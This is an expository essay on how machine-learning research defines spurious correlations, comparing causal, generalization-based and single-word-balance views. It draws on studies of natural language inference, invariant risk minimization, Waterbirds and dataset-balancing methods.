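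Another test changed the link between sentiment and label. In training, positive reviews had the positive label (helpful, or clothing) only 30% of the time. As that share rose in the test data, the accuracy of models without a penalty fell sharply, and at 80% the unpenalized helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

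These results support the theory, but the researchers had created the associations themselves. To link sentiment with helpfulness, for instance, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. They therefore knew more about the source of the association than a developer using an existing dataset usually would.

The researchers also tested an association they had not created. They used MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in MNLI contain negation words unusually often. The team split the examples by label and by whether they contained negation, then measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. The conditional penalty raised this accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the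 marginal penalty brought no improvement.

### Which way the arrow points

The researchers chose the conditional penalty for MNLI because they regarded the task as anti-causal. The dataset's writers were given a sentence and a label, and wrote a second sentence to fit. By contrast, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, treat words as causes of the label in the same task, because removing "not" from a sentence can turn a contradiction into something else. They conclude that a model should not be invariant to negation, which can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it.

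Both descriptions of MNLI are reasonable, because "the label" can mean two things. It can mean the label in the file, which existed before the sentence did and doesn't change when someone edits the sentence. It can also mean the label a competent reader would assign, which depends on the words.

Under the first meaning, the simple causal view would wrongly treat "brilliant" in a film review as just as spurious as an actor's name, because deleting the word from a posted review doesn't change the reviewer's star rating. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, avoids this problem by calling a correlated feature non-causal only if neither the feature nor the class causes the other. This definition makes "brilliant" legitimate, along with the signs of pneumonia in an X-ray, which the disease causes. But it also makes the chest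 tube legitimate, because the tube is there as a result of the pneumothorax, even though a network that relies on it would miss untreated patients.

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, propose to determine the causal direction from how people produced the data. If someone produced the output from the input, the input is the cause. By this test, summarization is causal and classifying the sentiment of reviews is anti-causal. For some tasks, the direction varies between datasets. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about a text they already had, so the answer came before the question. In Natural Questions, people typed queries into a search engine and annotators answered them later. Developers often combine such datasets without regard to the difference.

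A single dataset may mix the two directions. In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu and Jin (2023) distinguish a reviewer who picks a rating and then justifies it from one who describes the experience, weighs the pros and cons, and then chooses a rating. In a third case, an annotator reads someone else's review and infers the rating.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how common the first two cases are. They relied on a psychological finding that people often judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in each review. They assumed that the review had come first if the star rating was closer to the average score of all the sentences, and that the rating had come first if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one.

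| Reviews | Review first | Rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 54% | 46% |
| Mobile apps | 39% | 61% |

This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not ask the reviewers, and a method that assigns every review to one of two groups might split them fairly evenly while measuring little. But if the datasets are even roughly this mixed, no single signature is right for all their reviews.

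### Who draws the graph and who chooses *Z*

Developers rarely know the causal graph, and disputes about direction are part of this wider problem. Bell and Wang point out that developers can't learn the graph in the obvious way, by intervening, because a training set is a snapshot of the world that nobody can go back and manipulate. They cite one researcher who called extracting causal structure from such data a "hopeless task". The theorem in *ZIN* gives one reason for this pessimism, since it concerns pooled data in which either of two features could be the cause.

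With text, it may be unclear what the intervention is. Feder and colleagues consider changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether we think the writer's country affects only the spelling or also the subject. They also ask how anyone could turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable to generate and approximates them with rewrites by language models.

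Choosing *Z* is a separate difficulty. Counterfactual invariance can be defined equally well for a film's genre and for the reviewer's opinion of the film, and there is no mathematical reason to want invariance to one and not the other. Veitch and colleagues accept this, and informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, labeled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, using a policy they developed with domain experts. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a good response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either kind of response is acceptable. Race or gender can therefore be irrelevant in one prompt and essential in another.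 The researchers concede that the labels encode "contestable normative claims", and they withheld their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting their judgments as ground truth.

They then used the "invariant" pairs to train a small language model to write responses that another model would score highly. Ordinary training made the responses better but increased the differences between groups, partly because the scoring model gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The four training methods the team tried as remedies slowed this increase but did not prevent it. Even if one disputes the labels, the causal framework let the team define their goal precisely and measure how far short of it they fell.

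### Partial causal knowledge

Defenders of the causal view reply that we rarely need the whole causal graph. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the direction of causation "somewhat vexed" and doubts that anyone will write a complete and useful causal model of language. But we don't need to know what determines every word in a film review to know that its sentiment should not change with the actors' names. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to argue that correlations alone can't identify the harmful cues, and concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. If that is right, needing such knowledge is not a special weakness of the causal view.

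Feder and colleagues also expect researchers to work with partial models. Some would connect a text with facts about it, such as who wrote it. Others would describe local properties of language, for example that "San Francisco" is a single name whose two words have a single cause. They warn that a partial model may leave out a confounder, and they think such omissions are likely to be everywhere in language data.

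To show that a model misuses a cue, we need to know that changing the cue would alter the prediction but not the correct label. The first part is easier to establish and needs no causal graph, because anyone with access to the model can edit the input and run it again. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for models trained on MNLI. One language model proposed surface patterns that might predict the label. For patterns that passed statistical checks, a second removed the pattern from examples without changing how the two sentences were related, and a third checked the edits. Of ten patterns that predicted labels in the data, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. The second part still requires a judgment about whether an edited pair should keep the same label, which a language model makes in *UNMASK*.

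This reply is convincing for actors' names and hospital tokens, where hardly anyone disputes that the label should stay the same. It helps less with the longer, more detailed review. We may know the relevant part of the graph, including that enthusiasm produces the detail and that the detail leads to the votes, and still disagree about whether a model should use the detail.

Eisenstein also gives a practical reason to distrust non-causal cues. A change in conditions usually affects only a few parts of a causal system, and how often things occur together in texts is more likely to change than what words mean. A link that depends on how many book buyers visit a website is therefore more fragile than the link between "delicious" and a good review. But this is only a tendency. The tides and the brightness of the night do not cause each other, yet their link will last as long as the moon keeps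 its orbit.

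## The view that spurious means failing on other data

On the generalization view, a cue is spurious if its link to the label holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious "when we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. Someone who has only a tide table has good reason to use it to predict how bright tonight will be, and on this view the tide table is a legitimate cue.

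Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. They split the input into a core feature *C* and another feature *S*, and write *y* for whatever the model should predict. *S* is spurious if both of these hold:

- in training, *P*(*y* | *C*, *S*) ≠ *P*(*y* | *C*)
- in deployment, *P*(*y* | *C*, *S*) = *P*(*y* | *C*)

Here *P*(*y* | *C*) is the probability of *y* for someone who knows only the core feature, and *P*(*y* | *C*, *S*) is the probability for someone who knows both. So *S* helps predict *y* in training even after the model has used *C*, but adds nothing in deployment. The metal token on a chest X-ray would fit this definition if the model were used at a clinic that puts the same token on every scan.

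Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Some algorithms use only which of two points is lower, not the size of the difference. Stretching the function's values without changing their order doesn't affect such an algorithm, so the correct prediction stays the same. But the model's inputs were numerical summaries of the function, many of which do change. Its *R*² (the share of variation in outcomes it explains) fell from 0.85 on the original functions to 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to summaries that stretching can't affect scored 0.45 on both, and one whose summaries used only the ranks of the values scored 0.66 on both.

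### One predictor for every environment

Tanaka and colleagues could create the new data themselves. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method for developers who can't do this but have separate data from several environments, such as different countries. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert, so it learns to rely on the landscape and fails on cows at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country have green backgrounds, compared with 90% from another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures come from. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys this information.

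Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the difference. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w* that turns the features into a prediction. The pair must satisfy

*R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) ≤ *R*ₑ(*w*′ ∘ Φ) for every other classifier *w*′ and every training environment *e*,

where *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*. In other words, a single classifier has to be the best one for these features in all the environments at once. Among the pairs that meet this condition, IRM picks the one with the lowest total error.

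Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They gave each image the label 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Next they colored the images red for label 1 and green for label 0, with exceptions whose rate varied between environments:

| Environment | Shape matches label | Color matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First training set | 75% | 80% |
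| Second training set | 75% | 90% |
| Test set | 75% | 10% |

Color is the better cue in both training sets and much worse than guessing in the test set. These are also the rates in the first of the two processes Lin and colleagues used to show that pooled data can't identify the cause. When the environments are kept separate, the method can detect that color's relation to the label changes. A model given red should be about 80% confident of label 1 in the first training set and about 90% in the second, so no single level of confidence is right in both. For shape, the right level is 75% in all three sets. But the method needs a measure of error that takes confidence into account. If a model reported only a label, "red means 1" would be the best use of color in both training sets and would pass the method's test.

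| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its performance was fairly close to that of a model trained on images without color, though nothing in IRM's training specified that color was the problem.

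IRM is meant to rely on whichever cue has a stable link to the label, and that cue need not be shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes variants of the experiment in which color has the stable link and shape does not. On the generalization view, shape is then the spurious cue, though this may seem odd to a person reading the digits. The practical version of IRM, which replaces the strict condition with a penalty, failed most clearly in these variants.

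### How many environments are enough

In the colored digits, only one misleading property varies between environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask what happens when there are many. In their model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the relationship between the label and *d* other features, called environmental features, changes. They assume unlimited data from each of *E* environments.

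If the input is a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when *E* is greater than *d*. When *E* is *d* or less, the solution with the lowest error relies on environmental features. Suppose a background's blueness and brightness both predict the label, but how strongly each does so differs between two countries. Some weighted mix of the two can still have the same relationship with the label in both countries. The mix satisfies IRM's condition and improves the predictions, so IRM uses it. That relationship would normally not hold in a third country, but a photograph's background can vary in far more than two ways, so ruling out every such mix would take many more countries. Under some conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features even makes fewer training errors than the best stable one.

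More environments may not help when the input is a nonlinear function of the features, as is likely with images. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all the training data but acts like an ordinarily trained model on anything sufficiently different. The exceptions add little to IRM's penalty because they become exponentially rarer as *d* grows. If the environmental links are reversed in the test data, this predictor gets almost everything wrong. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and is nearly ideal by IRM's criterion, but not that training will always find it. Still, IRM has done poorly on harder images than digits. On Spawrious, a dataset of dog pictures, Lynch and colleagues report an average accuracy of 60.6% for IRM, 63.1% for ordinary training and 71.9% for the best of the six methods they compared, all using the same small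 network.

One can accept the generalization view and reject IRM. But the view is hard to apply if developers can't tell which links are stable, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a link can look stable in every environment a developer has and still fail in a new one.

### Stable links that are not causal

Bell and Wang's example of the tides shows how this view differs from the causal one. The tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, but neither causes the other, so on the causal view their correlation is spurious. On the generalization view it is legitimate, because the moon will still keep the two correlated next year. Bell and Wang contrast it with a chance correlation between the moon's phase and air quality, which appears in one sample but not in a new one and is spurious on both views.

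Defenders of the causal view can reply that the tides are an exception and that non-causal links usually fail before causal ones. Eisenstein's practical argument against non-causal cues was of this kind, and the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis generalizes it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes any distribution as a product of mechanisms, each of which is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. The hypothesis is that a small change in the distribution usually alters only some of the mechanisms.

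Suppose that smoking (*X*₁) causes a lung disease (*Y*), which causes a cough (*X*₂). Then

*P*(*X*₁, *Y*, *X*₂) = *P*(*X*₁) × *P*(*Y* | *X*₁) × *P*(*X*₂ | *Y*).

Predicting the disease from smoking requires only the middle factor. Predicting it from the cough requires Bayes' rule, which combines *P*(*X*₂ | *Y*) with the overall frequency of the disease, and that frequency depends on the other two factors. If more people take up smoking, or if a cold makes healthy people cough, the probability that someone with a cough has the disease changes, while a smoker's risk stays the same. A change in any of the three factors will usually change the prediction from the effect, but only a change in the middle one changes the prediction from the cause.

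This is also useful in practice because a developer with a causal model needs to adapt only the parts that changed, as *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out. But researchers mostly assume the hypothesis. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) notes that learning is impossible if the data can change in arbitrary ways, and assumes sparse shifts to make it possible. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyzes social surveys, still builds it in as a prior belief that each mechanism is unlikely to change.

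In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared two kinds of model on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains. They trained causal models on only the features that influence the outcome, and other models on every available feature. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain.

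*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the links between several of the causal features and the outcome changed between domains in these tasks. Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this before choosing the features, so their experiment may show that the assumptions behind causal generalization did not hold, rather than that causal predictors fail when those assumptions hold. The paper also finds it unsurprising that adding stable non-causal features helped. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it accepts the premise the generalization view needs, which is that some causal links in these data were unstable and some non-causal links were stable. A developer who cared about new domains would therefore have had to check stability directly.

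### Which shifts count

The main difficulty with this view is that every cue fails on some data. If the light sensor is under a street lamp, for example, the tides no longer predict what it measures. Bell and Wang compare the problem to the no-free-lunch theorems, because every correlation is absent from some possible data and would be spurious if a cue had to work on all of them. Someone therefore has to choose which data matter. Researchers often say only that a cue should keep working under "natural" shifts or in the real world, but Bell and Wang reply that a cue might work in another city and fail on another continent.

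Arjovsky and colleagues are unusually explicit about which changes in the data they consider. They allow extreme changes, even switching off the sun, but exclude any that would alter the expected value of the label given its direct causes. They show that a predictor is stable across all the allowed changes only if it uses nothing but those causes. The generalization view then agrees with the causal view, because the allowed changes can break any link to the label except the causal one. Someone who cared only about the next ten years at one coastal observatory would allow fewer changes, and the tides would not count as a spurious cue.

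In the cows and camels example, whether the background is a reliable cue depends on the intended use. On a dairy farm far from any camels, a green background is reliable evidence that the large animal in a blurry photograph is a cow. For an app that tourists will use at zoos and on beaches, the same background is misleading. Lynch and colleagues accept that spurious features are not always harmful, since people also use context. They consider a background harmful if it alone can make a model answer "cow" when there is no cow in the picture.

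The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

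An ordinarily trained network got 97.3% of test images right when the researchers weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training set. It got 60.0% right on the combination where it was least accurate.

Whether the network should have ignored the background depends on which of these mixtures we care about. If 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 1,060 of the waterbirds and 185 of the landbirds on water. If a bird on a water background were too blurred to recognize, "waterbird" would be right about 85% of the time. In the test set, the background carries no information, and "landbird" would be the better guess because landbirds are more common. Real waterbirds spend more time near water, so the training set may be closer to nature in this respect. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the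 test set to get enough unusual images to measure accuracy on them, not because they expected half of all waterbirds to be in forests.

Their training method also requires someone to choose the shifts. *Distributionally robust optimization* minimizes the error on the worst distribution in a set of possible test distributions. If the set is very broad, training optimizes for implausible distributions and the model becomes too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues used their knowledge of the spurious cue to narrow the set to all possible mixtures of the four combinations. With a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy in the worst combination was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

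A model trained this way may still fail under other shifts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

However, the choice can be somewhat inexact. In another task from Sagawa and colleagues, networks judged whether celebrities had blond or dark hair, and gender was the spurious cue. Grouping the training images by hair color and gender gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Grouping them instead by hair color, lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, still gave 78.9%, far above the 37.8% for ordinary training. A developer who knows roughly what will change can therefore get much of the benefit.

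Tanaka and colleagues had an even easier choice, since they could prove that stretching a function would not affect the algorithms they were comparing. No such proof exists for most photographs and texts, and the choice depends on what the developer expects and wants. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that people with different interests, including the intended users, define these tests.

### How recent definitions differ

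Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature with a non-causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. They add their own, which compares two features in a particular model. They consider pairs of inputs that differ in feature A but not in feature B, and pairs that differ in B but not in A. For each kind of pair, they measure how much more often the model gives the two inputs different labels than it should. A is a shortcut relative to B if this excess is larger for the pairs that differ in A.

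They prove that a feature which always matches the correct label can never be a shortcut, and that any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to that feature. The second result is weak, because the model's own output counts as a feature and always qualifies as a shortcut. Such a model therefore has a shortcut by this definition even if its errors have nothing to do with grass or color.

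| Source | When a cue is spurious or a shortcut | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) | It correlates with the label but is not relevant to the task | The relevant features |
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | It correlates with the label but is not predictive of it | Which features are truly predictive |
| Tanaka and colleagues (2026) | It adds information to the core feature in training but not in deployment | The core feature and the deployment data |
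| Li and colleagues (2026) | The model wrongly relies on it more than on another feature | The correct label for every input |

These definitions can conflict even on standard examples. In the colored digits, color still carries information in the test set, since red now usually means 0. It is not spurious under the definition from Tanaka and colleagues, because a spurious feature must add nothing in deployment. Lynch and colleagues, by contrast, build their tests around links that are positive in training and negative in the test data. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, also deliberately changes how often each answer is correct between training and test. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, require a useful benchmark to either reverse the spurious link or weaken it sufficiently.

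The causal status of color is no clearer. Arjovsky and colleagues chose each image's color according to its label, so the label causes the color. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that such a correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense, and they avoid the word.

The definition from Tanaka and colleagues also excludes cues that are redundant in training. When all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, someone who knows that a passage is code learns nothing more about its label from its language. So language is not spurious under this definition, even though a model that relied on it would fail on English code.

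## The view that every single-word correlation is spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a criterion for language tasks that needs only counts of words and labels, whereas the causal view and the generalization view need information that the dataset does not contain, such as a causal graph or examples from other places. They argue that if a task is supposed to test whether a machine understands language, no single word should give any information about the label. On this view, if "amazing" predicts a positive review, or "not" predicts a contradiction, the correlation is spurious, even if it holds in every collection of texts anyone has looked at.

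### Why one word should not be enough

The argument starts from the premise that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a critic can also write that it is amazing anyone paid to see the film. A competent speaker works out how the word is used in the sentence. Someone who guesses the rating from "amazing" alone relies on how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review. Gardner and colleagues regard this as a fact about word frequency rather than about how words combine. They conclude that a test of understanding has to remove such correlations.

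To make this precise, they describe an input as a list of *d* features, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the *i*th word is present and 0 if it is absent. The label *y* is also 0 or 1. A *competency problem* is a task in which

*p*(*y* = 1 | *x*ᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every feature *i*.

With three possible labels, as in natural language inference, each label would have a probability of one third given any word. The name alludes to competence, linguists' term for a speaker's knowledge of a language.

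The exclusive-or function that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied is a competency problem if every input is equally likely, because only the combination of its two numbers predicts the label. Similarly, a model has to use individual words to solve a competency problem in language, because all the information about the label is in their combinations. The criterion therefore doesn't require a model to ignore individual words.

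Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary, and they mostly use whole words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call this the "every-word" definition and argue that the same reasoning would make combinations of words spurious too. Gardner and colleagues also accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants accurate predictions about film reviews.

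### How a mild preference biases a dataset

Few datasets meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose a writer draws ideas for sentiment dataset examples from an unbiased pool, in which "amazing" is equally common with both labels. If an idea contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws another.

Out of 2,000 ideas that contain the word, 1,000 are positive and 1,000 are negative. The writer keeps all the positive ones and 1,000 × (1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The replacements go through the same filter, so they don't change the proportions, and in the finished dataset

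*p*(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The probability that an example containing the word is positive is 0.5 if the writer never rejects anything and 1 if the writer rejects every negative idea with the word. If *r*, the fraction of those negative ideas the writer rejects, is 0.1, the writer keeps 900 negative examples for every 1,000 positive ones, and the probability is 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

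A preference this mild is invisible in a small dataset. If *n* examples contain a word and there is no bias, the share of positive labels among them varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore detects a bias when the observed share is above

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√*n*.

The threshold falls to 0.526 when *n* is about 980. Even then, the test would miss the bias about half the time, because the observed share would fall below its expected value that often. For a 95% chance of detecting the bias, the word has to occur about 3,900 times. This figure uses the ordinary binomial variance, (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*), which Gardner and colleagues print with an extra square, apparently by mistake.

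Collecting more examples from the same writer makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, since one person's preferences may cancel another's. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as using a phrase they all picked up from the instructions. Gardner and colleagues model writers as rejecting ideas at random because the model is easy to analyze and produces datasets with the kinds of bias that researchers have found. They don't claim that people really write this way.

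### Words that predict labels in real datasets

Gardner and colleagues applied the same test to SNLI, an existing dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its three labels are *entailment* (the second sentence follows from the first), *contradiction* and *neutral*. They are about equally common, so the test compares the fraction of a word's occurrences that have a given label with one third. Because the vocabulary has 28,000 words, the team set a threshold that a word with no bias would pass by chance about once in 2.8 million tests. A word that occurs 100 times would have to appear with one label about 57% of the time to pass, while a word that occurs 10,000 times would need only about 36%.

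A very large number of words passed. Some were extreme cases that researchers already knew about, such as "nobody". Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training examples with "nobody" that are contradictions and 13 that are not. Other words have a much weaker link to a label but occur so often that chance can't explain the link. The words "for" and "to" gave the strongest statistical evidence for the neutral label, and "there" gave the strongest for entailment. Earlier studies had ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, which puts words like these far down the list.

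The team then checked whether models respond to such words. They took a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that had been trained on SNLI, and gave it a single word as one of the two sentences, leaving the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 most weakly linked. The model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. These inputs are artificial, and the researchers concede that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

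Some of the correlations have little to do with writers' habits. "Favorite" is one of the words most strongly linked to the neutral label in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues point out that the first sentence of each pair describes a photograph, and a photograph rarely shows what someone's favorite thing is. The first sentence therefore usually neither confirms nor contradicts a second sentence that mentions a favorite. A careful writer with no bias toward any label would probably produce the same correlation.

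Gardner and colleagues themselves make such an exception in a test on grammar, where the task is to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "we ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to the verb "ate", while in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun "spaghetti". Each feature is a verb paired with a preposition. With "have" and "of", as in "have a lot of projects", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, because English allows "of" to attach to "have" only in archaic or odd constructions. The pair therefore predicts the label almost perfectly, but the researchers say it is not an artifact. This is sensible, but it means that a correlation between a simple feature and a label can be a fact about the language, and we can't tell when it is from the statistics alone.

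### Attempts to remove the correlations

If correlations with single words are the problem, a developer might try to edit them away. A common method is to take existing examples, change a few words in each and label the results again. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this removes the bias. Let *e* be the probability that a word in an edited example was missing from the original, and let *s* be the probability that the edit changed the label. If edits to different words are independent, the probability of a positive label given the word becomes

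(1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)) / (2 − *r*).

This probability equals 0.5 only if the original data had no bias (*r* = 0), the word is always new (*e* = 1), or half of the edits change the label (*s* = 0.5). Changing the label every time can reverse the correlation. For example, if *r* is 0.1 and editors always flip a review's sentiment but leave "amazing" in place, the probability of a positive label given "amazing" goes from 0.526 to 0.474.

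Two sets of edited examples fit the formula. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, many words in the original questions predicted "yes". For the median word, editors changed the answer in about 43% of cases, and almost no word in the edited questions showed a significant bias. In a set of IMDb film reviews, the editors changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. The researchers treat the formula as a rough guide because real edits are never independent, as the proof assumes they are. They had published an incorrect version of the theorem before Sarthak Jain pointed out the error.

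Another approach is to discard examples. An earlier method selected SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a model during training, and models trained on these examples generalized better than models trained on the full dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer biased words among the ambiguous examples than in a random sample of the same size. They take this as support for their criterion, but discarding the easy examples changes much more than the balance of individual words, so the better generalization may have other causes.

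Serrano and colleagues tested the effect of word balance more directly. They used only natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, because they thought few people would dispute that a single word should be uninformative in those tasks. They kept all the training examples but gave some more weight than others, to bring thousands of words closer to an even split between labels. On question pairs from Quora, the average deviation from an even split fell from 15.4 percentage points to 4.7. On SNLI it fell only from 5.7 points to 4.0.

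They then compared a model's accuracy on test examples where a word appears with its usual label and on those where it appears with another. Models trained on the reweighted data still did better on the usual labels in both datasets, and the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was at most about 1 in 80,000. Part of the difference may arise because test examples with unusual labels are harder or contain more mistakes. The reweighting also strengthened correlations between word pairs and labels on average, so the models may have recovered the same information from the pairs.

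### Eisenstein's pizza and sushi

These studies assume that a correlation between a word and a label should be removed. Eisenstein questions this with the toy grammar mentioned earlier, which produces short reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". The subject sets the topic, and the verb and adjective together determine whether the review is positive or negative. The verb can be plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and the adjective can be favorable ("delicious") or unfavorable ("disappointing").

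A number *α*, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the food is associated with the sentiment:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | (1 + *α*)/4 | (1 − *α*)/4 |
| **Sushi** | (1 − *α*)/4 | (1 + *α*)/4 |

If *α* is 0.5, 37.5% of all reviews praise pizza and 12.5% criticize it, so 75% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review never changes its sentiment. This correlation is spurious on both the causal view and the single-word view, and the correlation would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

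Two more numbers describe how often reviewers use negation. A share *β*₊ of positive reviews use a plain verb and a favorable adjective ("was delicious"), and the rest negate an unfavorable one ("wasn't disappointing"). A share *β*₋ of negative reviews use a plain verb and an unfavorable adjective ("was disappointing"), and the rest negate a favorable one ("wasn't delicious").

Suppose both shares are 0.9, so that one review in ten contains a negation. Out of 100 positive reviews, 90 have a favorable adjective, compared with 10 out of 100 negative ones. "Delicious" therefore predicts a positive review 90% of the time. This happens because people tend to say that good food is delicious rather than that it isn't disappointing, not because any writer rejected examples or favored a word for an odd reason. Eisenstein argues that no reasonable definition of bias covers this case, and that Gardner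 and colleagues place the blame too narrowly on annotators.

The second charge is a little unfair, because Gardner and colleagues also mention the frequency of words in the source texts and give "amazing" in film reviews as an example. But their model of data collection begins with an unbiased pool in which every word is balanced. In Eisenstein's grammar, such a pool exists only if *α* is 0 and both *β*₊ and *β*₋ are exactly 0.5. A larger grammar would have to meet more such conditions, so a language in which no word predicts the label would be extremely rare.

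Real English is far from this balance. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, report that 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English contain a negation, even counting prefixes such as "un-". The figure is 16.0% in SST-2, a widely used dataset of sentences from film reviews. They examined SST-2 sentences with negation by hand and judged that 63% of the negations made no difference to the correct label. For instance, one critic complained of "unrelenting wretchedness", which would be just as negative without the "un-".

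If *β*₊ and *β*₋ both equal 0.5, the four combinations of verb and adjective are equally common, and neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the label. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the sentiment, and so does changing "delicious" to "disappointing". A word can therefore affect the label without predicting it. When "pizza" and "delicious" both predict a positive review, counting how often each word occurs with each label can't show that only "delicious" has anything to do with whether the reviewer liked the food.

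The balanced grammar is still useful as a test. A model that answers "positive" whenever the adjective is favorable and "negative" otherwise is right 90% of the time when both shares are 0.9 and 50% when both are 0.5. A model that reads the verb and the adjective together is always right. The two models would look similar on ordinary reviews, but balanced reviews would show that only the second handles negation. Eisenstein accepts this motivation, since the frequency of negation varies between datasets and a model that relies on negation being rare has not mastered the task.

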